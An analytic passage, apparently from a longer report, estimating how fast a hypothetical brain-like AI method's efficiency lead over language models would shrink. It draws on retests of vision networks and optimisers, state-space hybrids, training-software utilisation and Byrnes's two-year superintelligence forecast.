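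But the two networks had been trained under very different conditions. Training methods had improved a lot since 2015, yet papers that introduced new designs usually compared them with a ResNet-50 trained with its original recipe. In *ResNet strikes back*, Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021) kept ResNet-50's design but looked for a better training recipe. They then looked for a better recipe for DeiT-S, with the same number of passes through the data, and tried each recipe on both networks.

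| Network | Recipe tuned for ResNet-50 | Recipe tuned for DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.9% | 79.2% |
| DeiT-S | 79.6% | 80.4% |

Either network can win, depending on the training recipe. When each gets its own recipe, DeiT-S leads by half a point, so most of the 3.7-point lead came from training. The remaining difference is probably real, because rerunning the same recipe with a different random seed typically changes the score by about 0.1 points. On a second test set, DeiT-S led with both recipes, though by only 0.2 points with one of them.

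Some of ResNet-50's improvement required extra compute. Its best score, 80.4%, took 600 passes through the data, compared with 90 in the original recipe. A lighter recipe still reached 78.1% with 100 passes over pictures about half the size, which should take less arithmetic than the original training. After six years as the field's reference point, ResNet-50 therefore still had room to improve in both accuracy and efficiency.

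A few months later, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022), in *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, changed the design as well. They started with a ResNet-50 and trained it with a recipe from the Vision Transformer era, which raised its accuracy from 76.1% to 78.8%. Then they changed the network one feature at a time to make it more like Swin, a leading Vision Transformer, without adding attention. Among other changes, they widened the network, enlarged its filters and removed most of its activation functions. The final network, ConvNeXt, reached 82.0%, against 81.3% for a Swin model that used about the same amount of arithmetic per picture.

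Liu and colleagues also trained both designs on about 14 million pictures, more than ten times as many as before, because many researchers believed that Vision Transformers would pull ahead with more training data. ConvNeXt still matched Swin or led by a few tenths of a point.

Researchers had studied each of ConvNeXt's features separately over the previous decade, but nobody had combined them. The convolutional network caught up partly by adopting features from its challenger, so this spillover ran from challenger to incumbent, the opposite of the direction in the formula. If a brain-like method gave language-model developers ideas in the same way, the incumbent's yearly gain g would rise after the challenger appeared, and a forecast based on earlier years would overstate the challenger's surviving lead.

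The Vision Transformer lost its accuracy lead over the best convolutional networks of similar compute in less than two years, at least on these tests. But the design did not fade as the RHN had. Liu and colleagues write that Vision Transformers had begun to overtake convolutional networks as the favoured general-purpose design. A tie on accuracy may give developers who have already switched little reason to switch back.

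### Claims of faster optimisers

Most developers train language models with the AdamW optimiser. Researchers have proposed many replacements, usually claiming that theirs trains a model 1.4 to 2 times faster. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) retested ten of them on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters.

For models of up to about half a billion parameters, the team adjusted one setting at a time for every optimiser, including AdamW, until no change helped. They measured speed-up as the amount of text AdamW would need to reach a given loss, divided by the amount the other optimiser needed. They also varied the amount of training text from one to eight times that recommended under the Chinchilla correction, because earlier studies had mostly tested only one ratio of text to parameters.

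The AdamW baseline was badly tuned. Many papers had copied a training recipe from GPT-3, and changing only its learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast on a 100-million-parameter model. Eight of the ten published claims listed by Wen and colleagues are for a speed-up of exactly twofold, so a poor learning rate in the baseline could account for all of a typical claim. No optimiser was more than about 1.4 times faster than a well-tuned AdamW.

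The claim that an optimiser called Sophia was twice as fast as AdamW had a subtler cause. AdamW's learning rate was tuned properly, but the software did not fully shuffle the training text, which made a lower learning rate look best for AdamW. With properly shuffled text, Sophia gave no significant speed-up on models below half a billion parameters.

The best optimisers in the retest, including Muon and SOAP, adjust a layer's parameters together as a matrix. They were about 1.3 times faster than AdamW for models with up to 520 million parameters, but only about 1.1 times faster at 1.2 billion. At that size, their lower loss no longer improved benchmark scores. Based on the team's fitted curves, Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters when trained on the Chinchilla amount of text.

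Three months later, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, offered a different explanation for the shrinking advantage. Hundreds of trial runs for a large model would be too expensive, so developers use a rule to work out its settings from those of smaller models. The team derived rules for Muon, SOAP and a related optimiser, Shampoo. All three stayed about 1.4 times faster than AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters when the rules were right, but the advantage quickly disappeared as models grew if the rules were wrong.

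The second result is probably the better guide to what these optimisers can do at around a billion parameters. Wen and colleagues also used a rule to choose settings for their largest models, but checked it with a full search only for AdamW. Small errors matter because, as Qiu and colleagues point out, loss falls so slowly with compute that a 2% change in loss can change the estimated compute by 40%. At that rate, speed-ups of 1.1 and 1.4 differ by only about 1% in loss.

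The two studies point to comparisons that were unfair in opposite directions. The papers that introduced the optimisers compared them with an incumbent that had poor settings. At larger sizes, the challengers may have been the ones with poor settings, because their developers did not yet know how to scale them. A brain-like method that worked well in a small demonstration but disappointed in a large run might have the same problem, and its developers would need time to find out.

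The twofold gain that a commenter on Byrnes's post suggested for Muon looks too high on this evidence. *Muon* (2025) does report that the optimiser needs 48–52% of AdamW's operations, and slightly less in larger models. But it scaled Muon's updates so that both optimisers could use the same settings, and Wen and colleagues found that sharing settings makes the comparison unfair.

Muon also does extra computation at each step, which a comparison by amount of training text leaves out. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) tested generative models with 1.3 to 15 billion parameters and found that Muon was ahead after the same number of steps at every size, but AdamW reached the same intermediate losses in less time. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) tested two small language models and also found AdamW ahead after the same training time, because the standard version of Muon spent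 over half of that time on its own calculations. Wen and colleagues cite work that cut this overhead to below 10%.

Muon has still found users. Its inventors released it in 2024, and the following year the Chinese company Moonshot AI used a variant to train Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model. A rival to the Transformer would lose a 1.4-fold lead in less than four months if the Transformer improved threefold a year. But developers can add Muon to their existing training code, so its advantage becomes part of the Transformer's own progress.

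### State-space models

State-space models began as a rival to the Transformer's attention layers. An attention layer stores a separate record for every earlier token and compares each new token with all of them. When a text doubles in length, the number of comparisons roughly quadruples. A state-space layer instead keeps a summary of fixed size, called the state, and updates it at each token:

**h_t = A_t × h_(t−1) + B_t × x_t**

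**y_t = C_t × h_t**

Here x_t is the input at token t, h_t is the state and y_t is the output. A_t sets how much of the old state to keep, B_t what to add, and C_t what to read out. The computation grows in proportion to the length of the text, while the memory stays the same size. An LSTM must process a training text one step at a time, but the simpler update in a state-space layer lets a chip process many steps in parallel.

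A fixed state can save a lot of memory. For a text of 32,000 tokens, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, calculate that a full attention layer in their 7-billion-parameter model would store 512 megabytes, while a layer with a fixed state stores about 1 megabyte. But the fixed-state layer cannot look up an individual earlier token, so the state may no longer hold the information the model needs to copy a long passage or recall one name from it.

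S4, from 2021, uses the same parameters A, B and C at every token. Mamba, from December 2023, calculates them from the input, so the layer can keep an important word and let a trivial one fade. By 2024, several teams had stopped trying to replace all the attention layers and were building hybrids. One hybrid, Jamba, has about one attention layer for every seven Mamba layers (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026, *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*). The Mamba layers carry most of the context with little computation, and the few attention layers look up exact details.

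These early hybrids matched or beat pure Transformers on standard benchmarks and cost less to train and run, but they lagged on tasks that need deep reasoning. *CLASP* (2026) credits Nvidia's Nemotron 3 family with closing that gap.

In the best comparison at matched compute, Merrill and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI took Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter Transformer, and replaced three-quarters of its attention layers with Gated DeltaNet layers. These are close relatives of state-space layers but use a different rule to update their state. The team kept the size, speed and training text nearly the same and trained on up to 6 trillion tokens. The hybrid matched Olmo 3's loss on web text with 35% less compute and its score on the MMLU knowledge test with 49% less, which are compute multipliers of about 1.5 and 2.

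After this first stage of training, the hybrid was better than Olmo 3 at mathematics and multiple-choice questions but slightly worse at programming and general question answering. After the next stage, it led in every main category, though it remained slightly behind on two tests that the Olmo 3 developers had not used. The later comparison is also less clean because the team had changed some of the data and settings. On a test with texts of 64,000 tokens, the hybrid scored 76.9 and Olmo 3 scored 70.9 when both used the same method of adapting to long texts. The hybrid scored 85.0 with a newer method.

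Hybrids are now common among models with published designs. Alibaba used Gated DeltaNet layers in Qwen3-Next in 2025 and in Qwen 3.5 in 2026, and Moonshot AI used them in Kimi Linear. Falcon-H1 (2025) and Nemotron 3 both mix Mamba layers with attention. *Think Twice* (2026) describes a version of Metis-1.6 in which only three of twenty layers use attention. Tan and colleagues find growing use of hybrids across 59 releases from 14 model families, but also find that the strongest open models still rely on looking up individual tokens. Their inventory covers only documented designs, so it provides no evidence about models with secret designs.

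Transformer developers have thus adopted the state-space idea, four to five years after S4. The resulting hybrid has a 1.5- to 2-fold lead, which any language-model developer can get by changing some layers. In 2026, Merrill and colleagues still saw no consensus that the gain was worth the cost and risk of switching.

### How the Transformer won

Researchers were still improving the LSTM shortly before the Transformer displaced it. *Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling* (February 2016) cut perplexity on a billion-word benchmark from 54.1 to 30.6, mainly by making LSTMs larger. In July 2017, a tuned LSTM set a new record on the Penn Treebank, the same year the Transformer first beat recurrent networks at translation.

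Recurrent networks such as LSTMs remained the leading design for some time after that. *An Analysis of Neural Language Modeling at Multiple Scales* (March 2018) still reported that well-tuned LSTMs could beat more complex designs, though it noted that earlier attempts to use the best of them on larger collections of words had failed. *Assessing Language Models with Scaling Properties* (April 2018) described most of the promising neural language models as recurrent. OpenAI released its first GPT model, a Transformer, in 2018, followed by GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020. By then, Transformers had become the standard design for language and were spreading to image recognition.

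Better tuning kept the LSTM from being displaced by the RHN, but not by the Transformer. Melis and colleagues got much of their improvement from dropout, which helps on a collection as small as the Penn Treebank, but Gundlach and colleagues found that it hurts on large amounts of web text. As developers moved to bigger training runs, the Transformer's advantage grew and the LSTM's best settings stopped helping.

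The Transformer took one to three years to replace recurrent networks in research, and somewhat longer to reach the public. Google began using BERT, a Transformer, in its search engine in October 2019. ChatGPT, the first product to let a mass audience use a large Transformer directly, came out in November 2022, more than five years after the original Transformer paper.

The Transformer's developers also had a fairly small tooling deficit from the start, because they trained it by gradient descent on the same graphics chips that others already used for LSTMs. Its parallel structure suited those chips better than the LSTM's did.

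### How long maturity takes

Establishing the value of older methods took far longer. According to Liu and colleagues, researchers were training convolutional networks with backpropagation in the 1980s, but the networks' potential became clear only with AlexNet in late 2012. The LSTM dates from 1997.

| Method | First appeared | First large success | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks | 1980s | 2012, image recognition | over 20 |
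| LSTM | 1997 | by 2016, the largest language models | under 20 |
| Transformer | 2017 | 2018–2020, standard for language | 1–3 |
| State-space layers | 2021 | 2025–2026, widespread hybrids | 4–5 |
| Muon | 2024 | 2025, a trillion-parameter model | 1 |

The start and end dates are partly a matter of choice, but the spread in rates affects how much of a lead survives. Assuming mature tools and no spillover, if language models improve by 30% a year, a thousandfold lead shrinks to 270-fold in five years and about fivefold in 20. If they improve threefold a year, it shrinks to fourfold in five years and is gone long before 20.

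For much of the long period before convolutional networks were widely adopted, researchers lacked the computing power and labelled images to train them well. A brain-like method that needed as little compute as Byrnes expects would not need faster chips. But researchers would first have to find the algorithm, and the table covers only the years after a working version was published. Muon and the Transformer matured quickly partly because they changed so little of the existing training process, whereas a method with a new learning rule would change more of it.

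### How far the comparison holds

These cases are not a fair sample of challengers. Researchers rarely publish a new method that doesn't beat an existing one, so the first claims are probably too high on average. The retests are selected too, because Wen and colleagues chose optimisers partly because so many bold claims had led to so little adoption. The share of leads that vanished in these retests is therefore a poor estimate of the chance that the next lead will vanish.

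The earlier challengers' leads were also small. A claimed 1.4-fold speed-up disappears if the language-model baseline is twice as good as its critics think. The same correction would cut a thousandfold lead to 500-fold. Language models would then catch up about eight months sooner if they improve threefold a year, or about two years and eight months sooner if they improve by 30% a year. For a claim as large as Byrnes's, a poorly tuned baseline is a minor worry compared with the risk that the advantage won't carry over from small tasks to large ones, as happened with the biological learning rules that Bartunov and colleagues tested.

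The biggest difference is that all these challengers learned by gradient descent, so almost any improvement in training worked for both sides, perhaps after some adjustment. ResNet-50 could use training recipes from the Vision Transformer era, and developers could swap a recurrent layer into a Transformer and train the two together. A brain-like method with another learning rule could borrow less, so its tools would take longer to mature. Language-model developers would also find it harder to copy, which would help it keep its lead once its tools were ready.

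## How long software and tuning take to catch up

Developers have been building software around the Transformer for nine years, and a method with a different learning rule could use only part of it. Until its developers wrote the rest, the method would waste much of the chips' computing time. Engineering reports on language models give some idea of how large that waste would be at first, how many years it would last, and how much existing work the method could reuse.

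### What a training stack contains

Every training run depends on kernels, which are short programs that each carry out one operation, such as multiplying two tables of numbers, on one kind of chip. A slow kernel leaves most of the chip idle no matter how good the learning algorithm is.

A model too large for one chip also needs software to divide the work. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, Meta, 2024) describes dividing it in four ways at once: splitting up single layers, placing different layers on different chips, cutting long texts into segments, and giving different examples to different groups of chips. The chips exchange results at every step, so one slow chip can hold up thousands. Over 54 days the team counted 466 interruptions, about one every three hours, mostly from faulty hardware. Software handled nearly all of them, and only three required significant manual work.

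Low-precision arithmetic stores each number in fewer bits. Recent Nvidia chips process 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, but the rounding errors can ruin a training run. Nvidia's software had supported 8-bit training for some time before any open large model used it, according to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025). DeepSeek's engineers had to give each small block of numbers its own scale and add up the results at higher precision. They tested the scheme on models with 16 and 230 billion parameters before relying on it, and the relative loss of accuracy stayed below 0.25%.

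The same team also designed a logarithmic number format that was more accurate than the standard 8-bit formats in the team's tests. It dropped the format because converting numbers to and from it on existing chips could add 50–100% overhead to communication. Inventors of a new learning method could likewise end up dropping an idea that works mathematically but runs poorly on existing chips.

Developers also need settings that keep a long run stable and a data pipeline that always has the next batch of text ready. *MegaScale* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes how ByteDance prepares the next batch while the chips are still exchanging results from the last one. ByteDance also found problems that appear only in large runs. Starting a job on 2,048 chips with Megatron-LM, Nvidia's open training framework, took about 17 minutes, which slows down anyone testing a small change. Another job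 gradually slowed because routine memory clean-ups put the chips increasingly out of sync. A brain-like method that needed only ten chips would avoid most such problems.

### FlashAttention

The Transformer's attention step is the best-documented case of a slow kernel. A chip such as Nvidia's A100 has 40 to 80 gigabytes of main memory, which moves up to 2 terabytes a second. It also has about 20 megabytes of on-chip memory in total, which sits next to the processors and moves roughly 19 terabytes a second.

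For a text of N tokens, attention calculates an N × N table of scores, converts each row into weights that add up to one, and uses the weights to combine information from the tokens. Standard code wrote the table of scores, and then the table of weights, to main memory and read each one back for the next step. With 1,024 tokens, each table has more than a million entries.

*FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) splits the attention calculation into blocks that fit in on-chip memory. Each attention weight depends on its whole row, so the program keeps a running maximum and total for each row and corrects its earlier results as new blocks arrive, which gives the same answer as the unsplit calculation. When training needs the table of attention weights again to calculate the adjustments, the program recomputes it block by block instead of fetching it from main memory.

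| Attention in a medium-sized GPT-2, one A100 | Standard code | FlashAttention |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (billions of operations) | 66.6 | 75.2 |
| Main-memory traffic (gigabytes) | 40.3 | 4.4 |
| Time (milliseconds) | 41.7 | 7.3 |

FlashAttention does 13% more arithmetic than standard attention but runs 5.7 times faster, because it moves only a ninth as much data. An analyst who counted only operations would rate it as slightly less efficient.

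How much new software speeds up a whole training run depends on the code it replaces. Dao and colleagues trained GPT-2 about three times faster than common public implementations did, but beat the speed record for training the model BERT by only 15%. The engineers who set that record had presumably already removed much of the waste from their code.

FlashAttention appeared in May 2022, almost five years after the Transformer. Dao and colleagues describe its two main techniques as well established, so engineers could probably have written something like it years earlier. Developers of a brain-like method may overlook similar gains for just as long, though they now have FlashAttention as an example.

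Before FlashAttention, researchers had tried to speed up attention by approximating it. Many of their methods needed far fewer operations but ran no faster because they didn't account for the time spent moving data, and few developers adopted them. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) credits FlashAttention and its successors with making exact attention competitive in speed with the approximations. Better code for exact attention had thus removed much of the approximations' advantage without any change to the model. But Dao and colleagues also wrote a version of FlashAttention that skips parts of the table of attention scores, and it ran two to four times faster than the original, so approximate methods could benefit from the same idea.

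Software has to be tuned again for each new generation of chips. Nvidia's Blackwell data-centre chips have a new kind of on-chip memory, and attention kernels need a redesign to take full advantage of it (*MpFA*, 2026). Once engineers know a chip well, the remaining gains are small. The kernel in *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) was on average 7.3% faster than FlashAttention-4, the version for Blackwell, but slightly slower in one of the four types of calculation tested.

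### Utilisation in large training runs

A run's hardware utilisation combines the effects of all this software.

*Megatron-LM* (Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues, 2019) reported 30% of peak speed on a single chip and a sustained 15.1 × 10^15 operations per second on 512 chips, about 23% of peak. Two years later, *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) reported 52% on 3,072 chips. About a quarter of the operations counted were repeats that save memory, so the useful share was nearer 39%. For Google's PaLM, *MLSYSIM* (2026) gives 57.8% with repeated operations and 46.2% without. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) calculates 49.5% for Meta's original 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model.

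| Year | Run | Chips | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Megatron-LM, 8.3 billion parameters | 512 | 23% |
| 2021 | Megatron-LM, 1 trillion parameters | 3,072 | about 39% |
| 2022 | PaLM, 540 billion | 6,144 | 46% |
| 2023 | LLaMA, 65 billion | 2,048 | 49.5% |
| 2024 | MegaScale test, 175 billion | 12,288 | 55% |
| 2024 | Llama 3, 405 billion | 16,384 | 38–41% |
| 2025 | Llama 4 Behemoth | 32,000 | about 20% (8-bit) |

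The last figure is low because Behemoth used 8-bit numbers, which double the theoretical peak. Meta reported 390 × 10^12 operations per second per chip for Behemoth, about the same as for Llama 3, but that speed is only half the percentage of the doubled peak. Low figures also occur on the newest chips. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% of the 16-bit peak on Nvidia's B300 after optimisation, or 18% including the slow periods after restarts.

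Between the 2019 Megatron-LM run and Llama 3, the total speed of the training cluster rose about 430-fold. Llama 3 used 32 times as many chips, and each chip had a peak speed nearly eight times higher. Higher utilisation contributed only a factor of 1.8.

Much of the engineering went into keeping utilisation from falling as chips were added. When Jiang and colleagues ran the same model with Megatron-LM on 12,288 chips instead of 3,072, utilisation fell from 48.7% to 41.2%, because each chip had less work to do between exchanges and spent more of its time waiting. Utilisation also fell on ByteDance's own system, from 59.1% to 55.2%. The 2021 Megatron-LM paper contains a worse case, in which doubling the chips from 768 to 1,536 left the estimated training time for a 175-billion-parameter model at 74 days when the model was divided in one simpler way.

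High utilization is easier to reach on small clusters. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports 56% on 128 chips, a little above the best result in the table. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends aiming for more than 40% and investigating any run that falls below 30%.

### A method that starts at 2%

Suppose a new method needs a thousandth of the operations that language models need, but runs at 2% utilisation while they run at 40%. Its lead in chip time is then 50-fold instead of 1,000-fold. Engineers could recover the missing factor of 20 by raising its utilisation to 40%, but language models would improve in the meantime.

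| Years to get from 2% to 40% | Lead left if language models improve by 30% a year | Lead left if they improve threefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 770 | 330 |
| 2 | 590 | 110 |
| 5 | 270 | 4 |

The 20-fold gain equals 2.7 years of progress at threefold a year, or about 11 years at 30% a year. Engineers can make it only once, because a method at 40% utilisation can gain at most another factor of 2.5 before it reaches the chip's peak. Language models have the same limit, so their developers can't get a threefold gain from utilisation every year either.

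Utilisation as low as 2% is plausible for a method that copies the brain closely. An A100 can do at least 150 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte from main memory. Language-model code keeps the processors busy by using each parameter it fetches for many tokens. A brain-like method that learned from one moment of experience at a time would fetch a two-byte connection strength and use it for only one multiplication and one addition. At one operation per byte, it would run at under 1% of peak. Better code alone might not solve this, because Byrnes's upper estimates of the brain's stored information, 10 to 100 gigabytes, far exceed the 20 megabytes of on-chip memory. The developers would have to change the method so that it processed many experiences at once, spread it over many chips, or wait for different hardware. Predictive coding would not have this particular problem, because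 it consists mostly of multiplying tables of numbers for batches of examples.

A method that needs very little compute can be practical even with inefficient software. Ten H100 chips would take 58 days at 40% utilisation, or more than three years at 2%, to perform the 2 × 10^22 FLOP that Byrnes predicts. A company could finish in 12 days at 2% utilisation by renting 1,000 chips, as long as using more chips did not lower utilisation further. This would cost around $850,000 at about $3 per chip-hour, the price implied by Karpathy's nanochat run, so a large company would not have to wait for better code, though a small research group might.

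### How large the deficit is and how long it lasts

The move from 2% to 40% is a 20-fold gain, which matches Byrnes's guess in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* for the improvement over a slapdash first implementation. No published comparison tests that guess for a whole training system.

The evidence is better for his second guess, that a threefold gain might remain many months later. Jiang and colleagues started with Megatron-LM, which Nvidia had been developing for over four years, and raised its utilisation on 256 chips from 47.7% to 65.3%, a factor of 1.37. Of this 17.6-point gain, 6.2 points came from letting the chips calculate and communicate at the same time, 5.6 from two changes to the Transformer's design, 3 from larger batches, and the rest from faster kernels and smaller fixes. Nvidia's engineers had earlier gained 11–19% just by merging small operations so that the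 chip fetched its data less often. The gain from FlashAttention ranged from 15% to threefold, depending on the starting point.

There was more to gain on less familiar hardware. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models* (Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues, 2026) describes training on Intel chips, for which far fewer people have written language-model code. New kernels and a better way of dividing the optimiser's work made training up to 1.71 times faster. Several gains of this size would together make training about three times faster, so Byrnes's second guess is reasonable for a method that has already had some attention.

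The Transformer's history suggests that a new method makes up most of its deficit in software and tuning early. In 2019, two years after their invention, Transformers ran at more than half the utilisation of Llama 3. By 2021 they reached about Llama 3's level, though on fewer chips. Other discoveries took longer, including FlashAttention and the Chinchilla correction in 2022 and 8-bit training of an open large model in 2024.

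Utilisation explains only part of the deficit, because poor settings waste operations as well as time. The retests of optimisers showed that a wrong learning rate alone could double the operations needed for training, even with AdamW, which developers had used for years. A new method would have more unfamiliar settings, and developers would have no past experience with it to draw on.

For a method that consists mainly of large matrix multiplications, a fair guess is that u starts near 1/20 and reaches 1/3 after one to two years and 2/3 after about five. A method with irregular memory use could take longer or never get that far. These guesses are based on the Transformer, which suited graphics chips from the start and soon had many engineers working on it.

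On this timetable, the challenger should not always wait for mature tools. With an initial thousandfold lead and no spillover, if language models improve threefold a year, the challenger would be 37 times more efficient than they are after two years but only 2.7 times after five. Between those dates, better tools double its efficiency, while language models improve 27-fold. If language models improve by only 30% a year, the lead hardly changes, going from about 200 times after two years to 180 times after five.

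A method that needs little compute might mature faster than the Transformer did. Byrnes expects his brain-like method to need so little that its developers could test changes much more often than language-model developers can. If a full training run takes days, they can test every change at full scale. DeepSeek's engineers had to test each technique on smaller models and then combine the techniques in a single large run.

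### Which gains a challenger inherits

Developers of a new method can use general tools from the start. Compilers turn ordinary code into reasonably fast programs for a chip, and libraries such as PyTorch include ready-made kernels for common operations. Software that schedules jobs, detects broken chips and restarts failed runs hardly depends on what the model is learning. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) describes a newer design, a hybrid of Mamba and Transformer layers, that trained for about 30 days on 6,144 chips under an existing Nvidia service that monitors large jobs and restarts them.

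Good shared software can also save an outside team years of work. *GPT-SW3* (2023), a project to build language models for the Nordic languages, used Nvidia's framework on 160 chips. Its larger models achieved about the same utilisation as Nvidia's own, while its smaller ones did much worse. But these were ordinary Transformers, which Nvidia had written the framework to train.

| What improved language models | Would a method with another learning rule gain from it? |
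|---|---|
| Compilers and general libraries | Yes |
| Job scheduling and recovery from faults | Yes |
| Fast matrix multiplication | If the method uses large matrices |
| Dividing work over many chips | Partly, but what the chips exchange may differ |
| 8-bit number formats | The chips support them, but the method needs its own way to control rounding errors |
| Attention kernels | Only if it uses attention |
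| Transformer settings | Hardly, though ways of finding settings may carry over |
| Text data | Little, if it does not learn from text |
| Distillation | Little, if it does not imitate other models |

DeepSeek published its 8-bit matrix kernels and its software for sending tokens between chips. Many kinds of network could benefit from the matrix kernels. The communication software is for mixture-of-experts models and has little value for other designs.

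Settings carry over badly, but procedures for finding them may carry over better. For Llama 4, Meta developed MetaP, a technique for choosing learning rates that keep working well as a model's width, depth, batch size and training text change. Experiments with predictive coding in very deep networks have shown that a related idea can work for a different learning rule.

Some large gains come from solving problems specific to attention. According to Byrnes, the memory needs of the original Transformer would have reduced utilisation almost to zero on long texts. A change in 2019 made long texts practical but reduced performance somewhat, and later designs recovered most of the loss. A competing method without attention would not have this problem, so it would not benefit from the solution.

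We can estimate s from Byrnes's rough breakdown of the nanochat result. Excluding hardware, the gain was 100-fold. A challenger that could use all the improvements in data and optimisation but none in the algorithm would inherit a 20-fold gain, so s would be about 0.65. The brain-like method that Byrnes expects would get almost nothing from the data improvements. If it could also use only half of the optimisation improvements, measured on a logarithmic scale, s would be about 0.1. At the nanochat rate of 1.9-fold a year, a thousandfold lead with mature tools would shrink in five years to about 320-fold if s is 0.65, and to about 50-fold if s is 0.1.

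These values of s are no more precise than the breakdown they come from, and they apply only to future gains. An existing compiler raises the challenger's starting u, and only later improvements to it count towards s.

### AI systems that write the software

AI systems now write some of this software, which could speed up both sides. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* examines contributions to the code of Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant. The share of working days on which contributors added code that would have taken very high effort rose from about 2% in the second quarter of 2025 to about 8% a year later. Epoch AI treats this as a sign that AI is helping, but the figure covers only one software product and does not measure progress in training efficiency.

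Writing kernels is a natural task for AI systems because a program can check whether a new kernel gives the right answer and how fast it runs. *AVO* (2026) uses AI agents to search autonomously for attention kernels for Blackwell chips. In *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026), coding agents wrote attention kernels for two generations of Nvidia chips, with headline speeds of up to twice FlashAttention's in some unusual cases.

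Most of that twofold gain came from outside the kernel. The calculations took only 50 to 100 millionths of a second, and FlashAttention-4 spent much of that time preparing and launching them. When the researchers timed only the kernels, the two were almost equally fast. Nvidia's own library, cuDNN, was the fastest existing option in 92 of the 124 Blackwell tests, and including it reduced the agents' overall advantage. In another case, the agents' kernel was already faster, but an unnecessary copy between chip and host computer had hidden this by adding 38 millionths of a second per call.

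Saving launch time helps less in large training runs, where each calculation takes longer. The results fit those of Stashuk and colleagues, who, working by hand, achieved only a modest gain on the same chip. After four years of work on attention kernels, neither people nor AI agents have much left to gain without new hardware. They would have far more to gain from tuning a new method that runs at 2% utilisation.

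If AI speeds up work on both sides equally, the lead the challenger has left when it matures does not change. Suppose the challenger would need five years to mature while language models improve threefold a year, and AI then doubles the speed of both. The challenger matures in two and a half years, but language models make five years' worth of progress in that time, so a thousandfold lead still shrinks to about fourfold. If only the challenger's work speeds up, the lead shrinks to about 64-fold. If only work on language models speeds up, the lead falls to about 0.02, which means the challenger needs about 60 times as much compute as language models.

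AI could help the challenger's developers more than it helps language-model developers. Catching up consists largely of well-defined tasks, such as making a program run faster without changing its output, and an AI system could adapt engineers' solutions to many similar problems in language models. If the challenger's experiments also need little compute, its developers can test the AI's suggestions quickly, while language-model developers have to wait for expensive runs. On the other hand, AI systems have been trained on far more Transformer code than code for an unfamiliar learning rule, and they may make more mistakes with the latter. The companies with the best AI systems and the most chips also develop language models, and can use their newest systems before anyone else.

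Adding AI workers may not speed up either side in proportion. Epoch AI argues in a July 2026 report that even millions of automated researchers could be limited by how well they can divide their work and combine the results. The work of optimising separate kernels is easy to divide because each kernel has its own test. Finding out why a new learning rule becomes unstable after a week of training may be harder to divide, since each experiment depends on the result of the one before.

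## What researchers argue about the length of the race

Steven Byrnes expects a brain-like method to go from obscurity to superintelligence in two years or less. Ryan Greenblatt expects this to take longer and require far more compute. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, expects the companies that build language models to adopt the new method themselves. They disagree about how much compute the first useful version would take, who would have it, and whether language models would still be improving by then.

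### Byrnes's two-year limit

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes counts from when the new method becomes clearly relevant to general AI, for instance by helping with AI research or opening up large new markets. Until then, he expects it to be about as well known as probabilistic programming is today, a niche technique with a few commercial uses and some enthusiastic supporters. He estimates that reaching superintelligence will then take 0 to 30 person-years of work. By superintelligence he means AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. Fifteen researchers could do 30 person-years of work in two years, which is also his upper limit in calendar time. His lower limit is zero because a single training run might pass both thresholds. He compares this with AI 2027, a scenario based on language models, in which the same progress takes millions of person-years.

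Byrnes bases this mainly on the human cortex. The instructions for building a brain have to fit in a small genome, and little evolution separates people from chimpanzees. Yet people with the same brain design invented farming, computers and rockets. He concludes that a fairly simple learning algorithm can produce general ability. The cortex is good evidence that such an algorithm exists, but not that anyone will find it soon. Byrnes points out that decades of work and billions of dollars have not been enough to find it, and he guesses that it will take another 5 to 25 years.

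His second reason is that the method would not learn by imitating text. A language model becomes useful early because it copies what people already know. A method that has to work everything out for itself would look useless for much longer. Byrnes thinks that by the time it could do intellectual work that language models can't, its developers would have solved nearly all the hard problems. AlphaZero's developers needed a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled human player, but little more to go far beyond it. He challenges critics to name an obstacle that would keep a method already doing impressive work below superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of experiments. If developers got stuck, they could look for missing tricks in some 100,000 neuroscience papers.

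Byrnes also expects experiments to need little compute and most of the efficiency work to happen early, while the method is still obscure. He argues that nobody would wait for a year-long training run if a few months spent on faster code could shorten it to weeks. That incentive is real, but researchers didn't develop FlashAttention until five years after the Transformer, despite strong incentives. Even so, a remaining threefold inefficiency would only reduce a thousandfold lead to about 330-fold.

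Byrnes's method could lose much more of its lead before it is discovered. His thousandfold figure compares the method with the language models of 2022, and he expects the discovery to take 5 to 25 years from 2025, which puts it between 2030 and 2050. If language models improve by 30% a year, the lead falls to about 120-fold in 2030 and is gone by 2048. If they improve threefold a year, it is gone by 2028, before the earliest date in his range. The method could therefore easily arrive with no lead on tasks that language models can do. His forecast of a large gap depends on there being important tasks that language models can't do, however many resources they use.

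### Whether small improvements would slow the challenger

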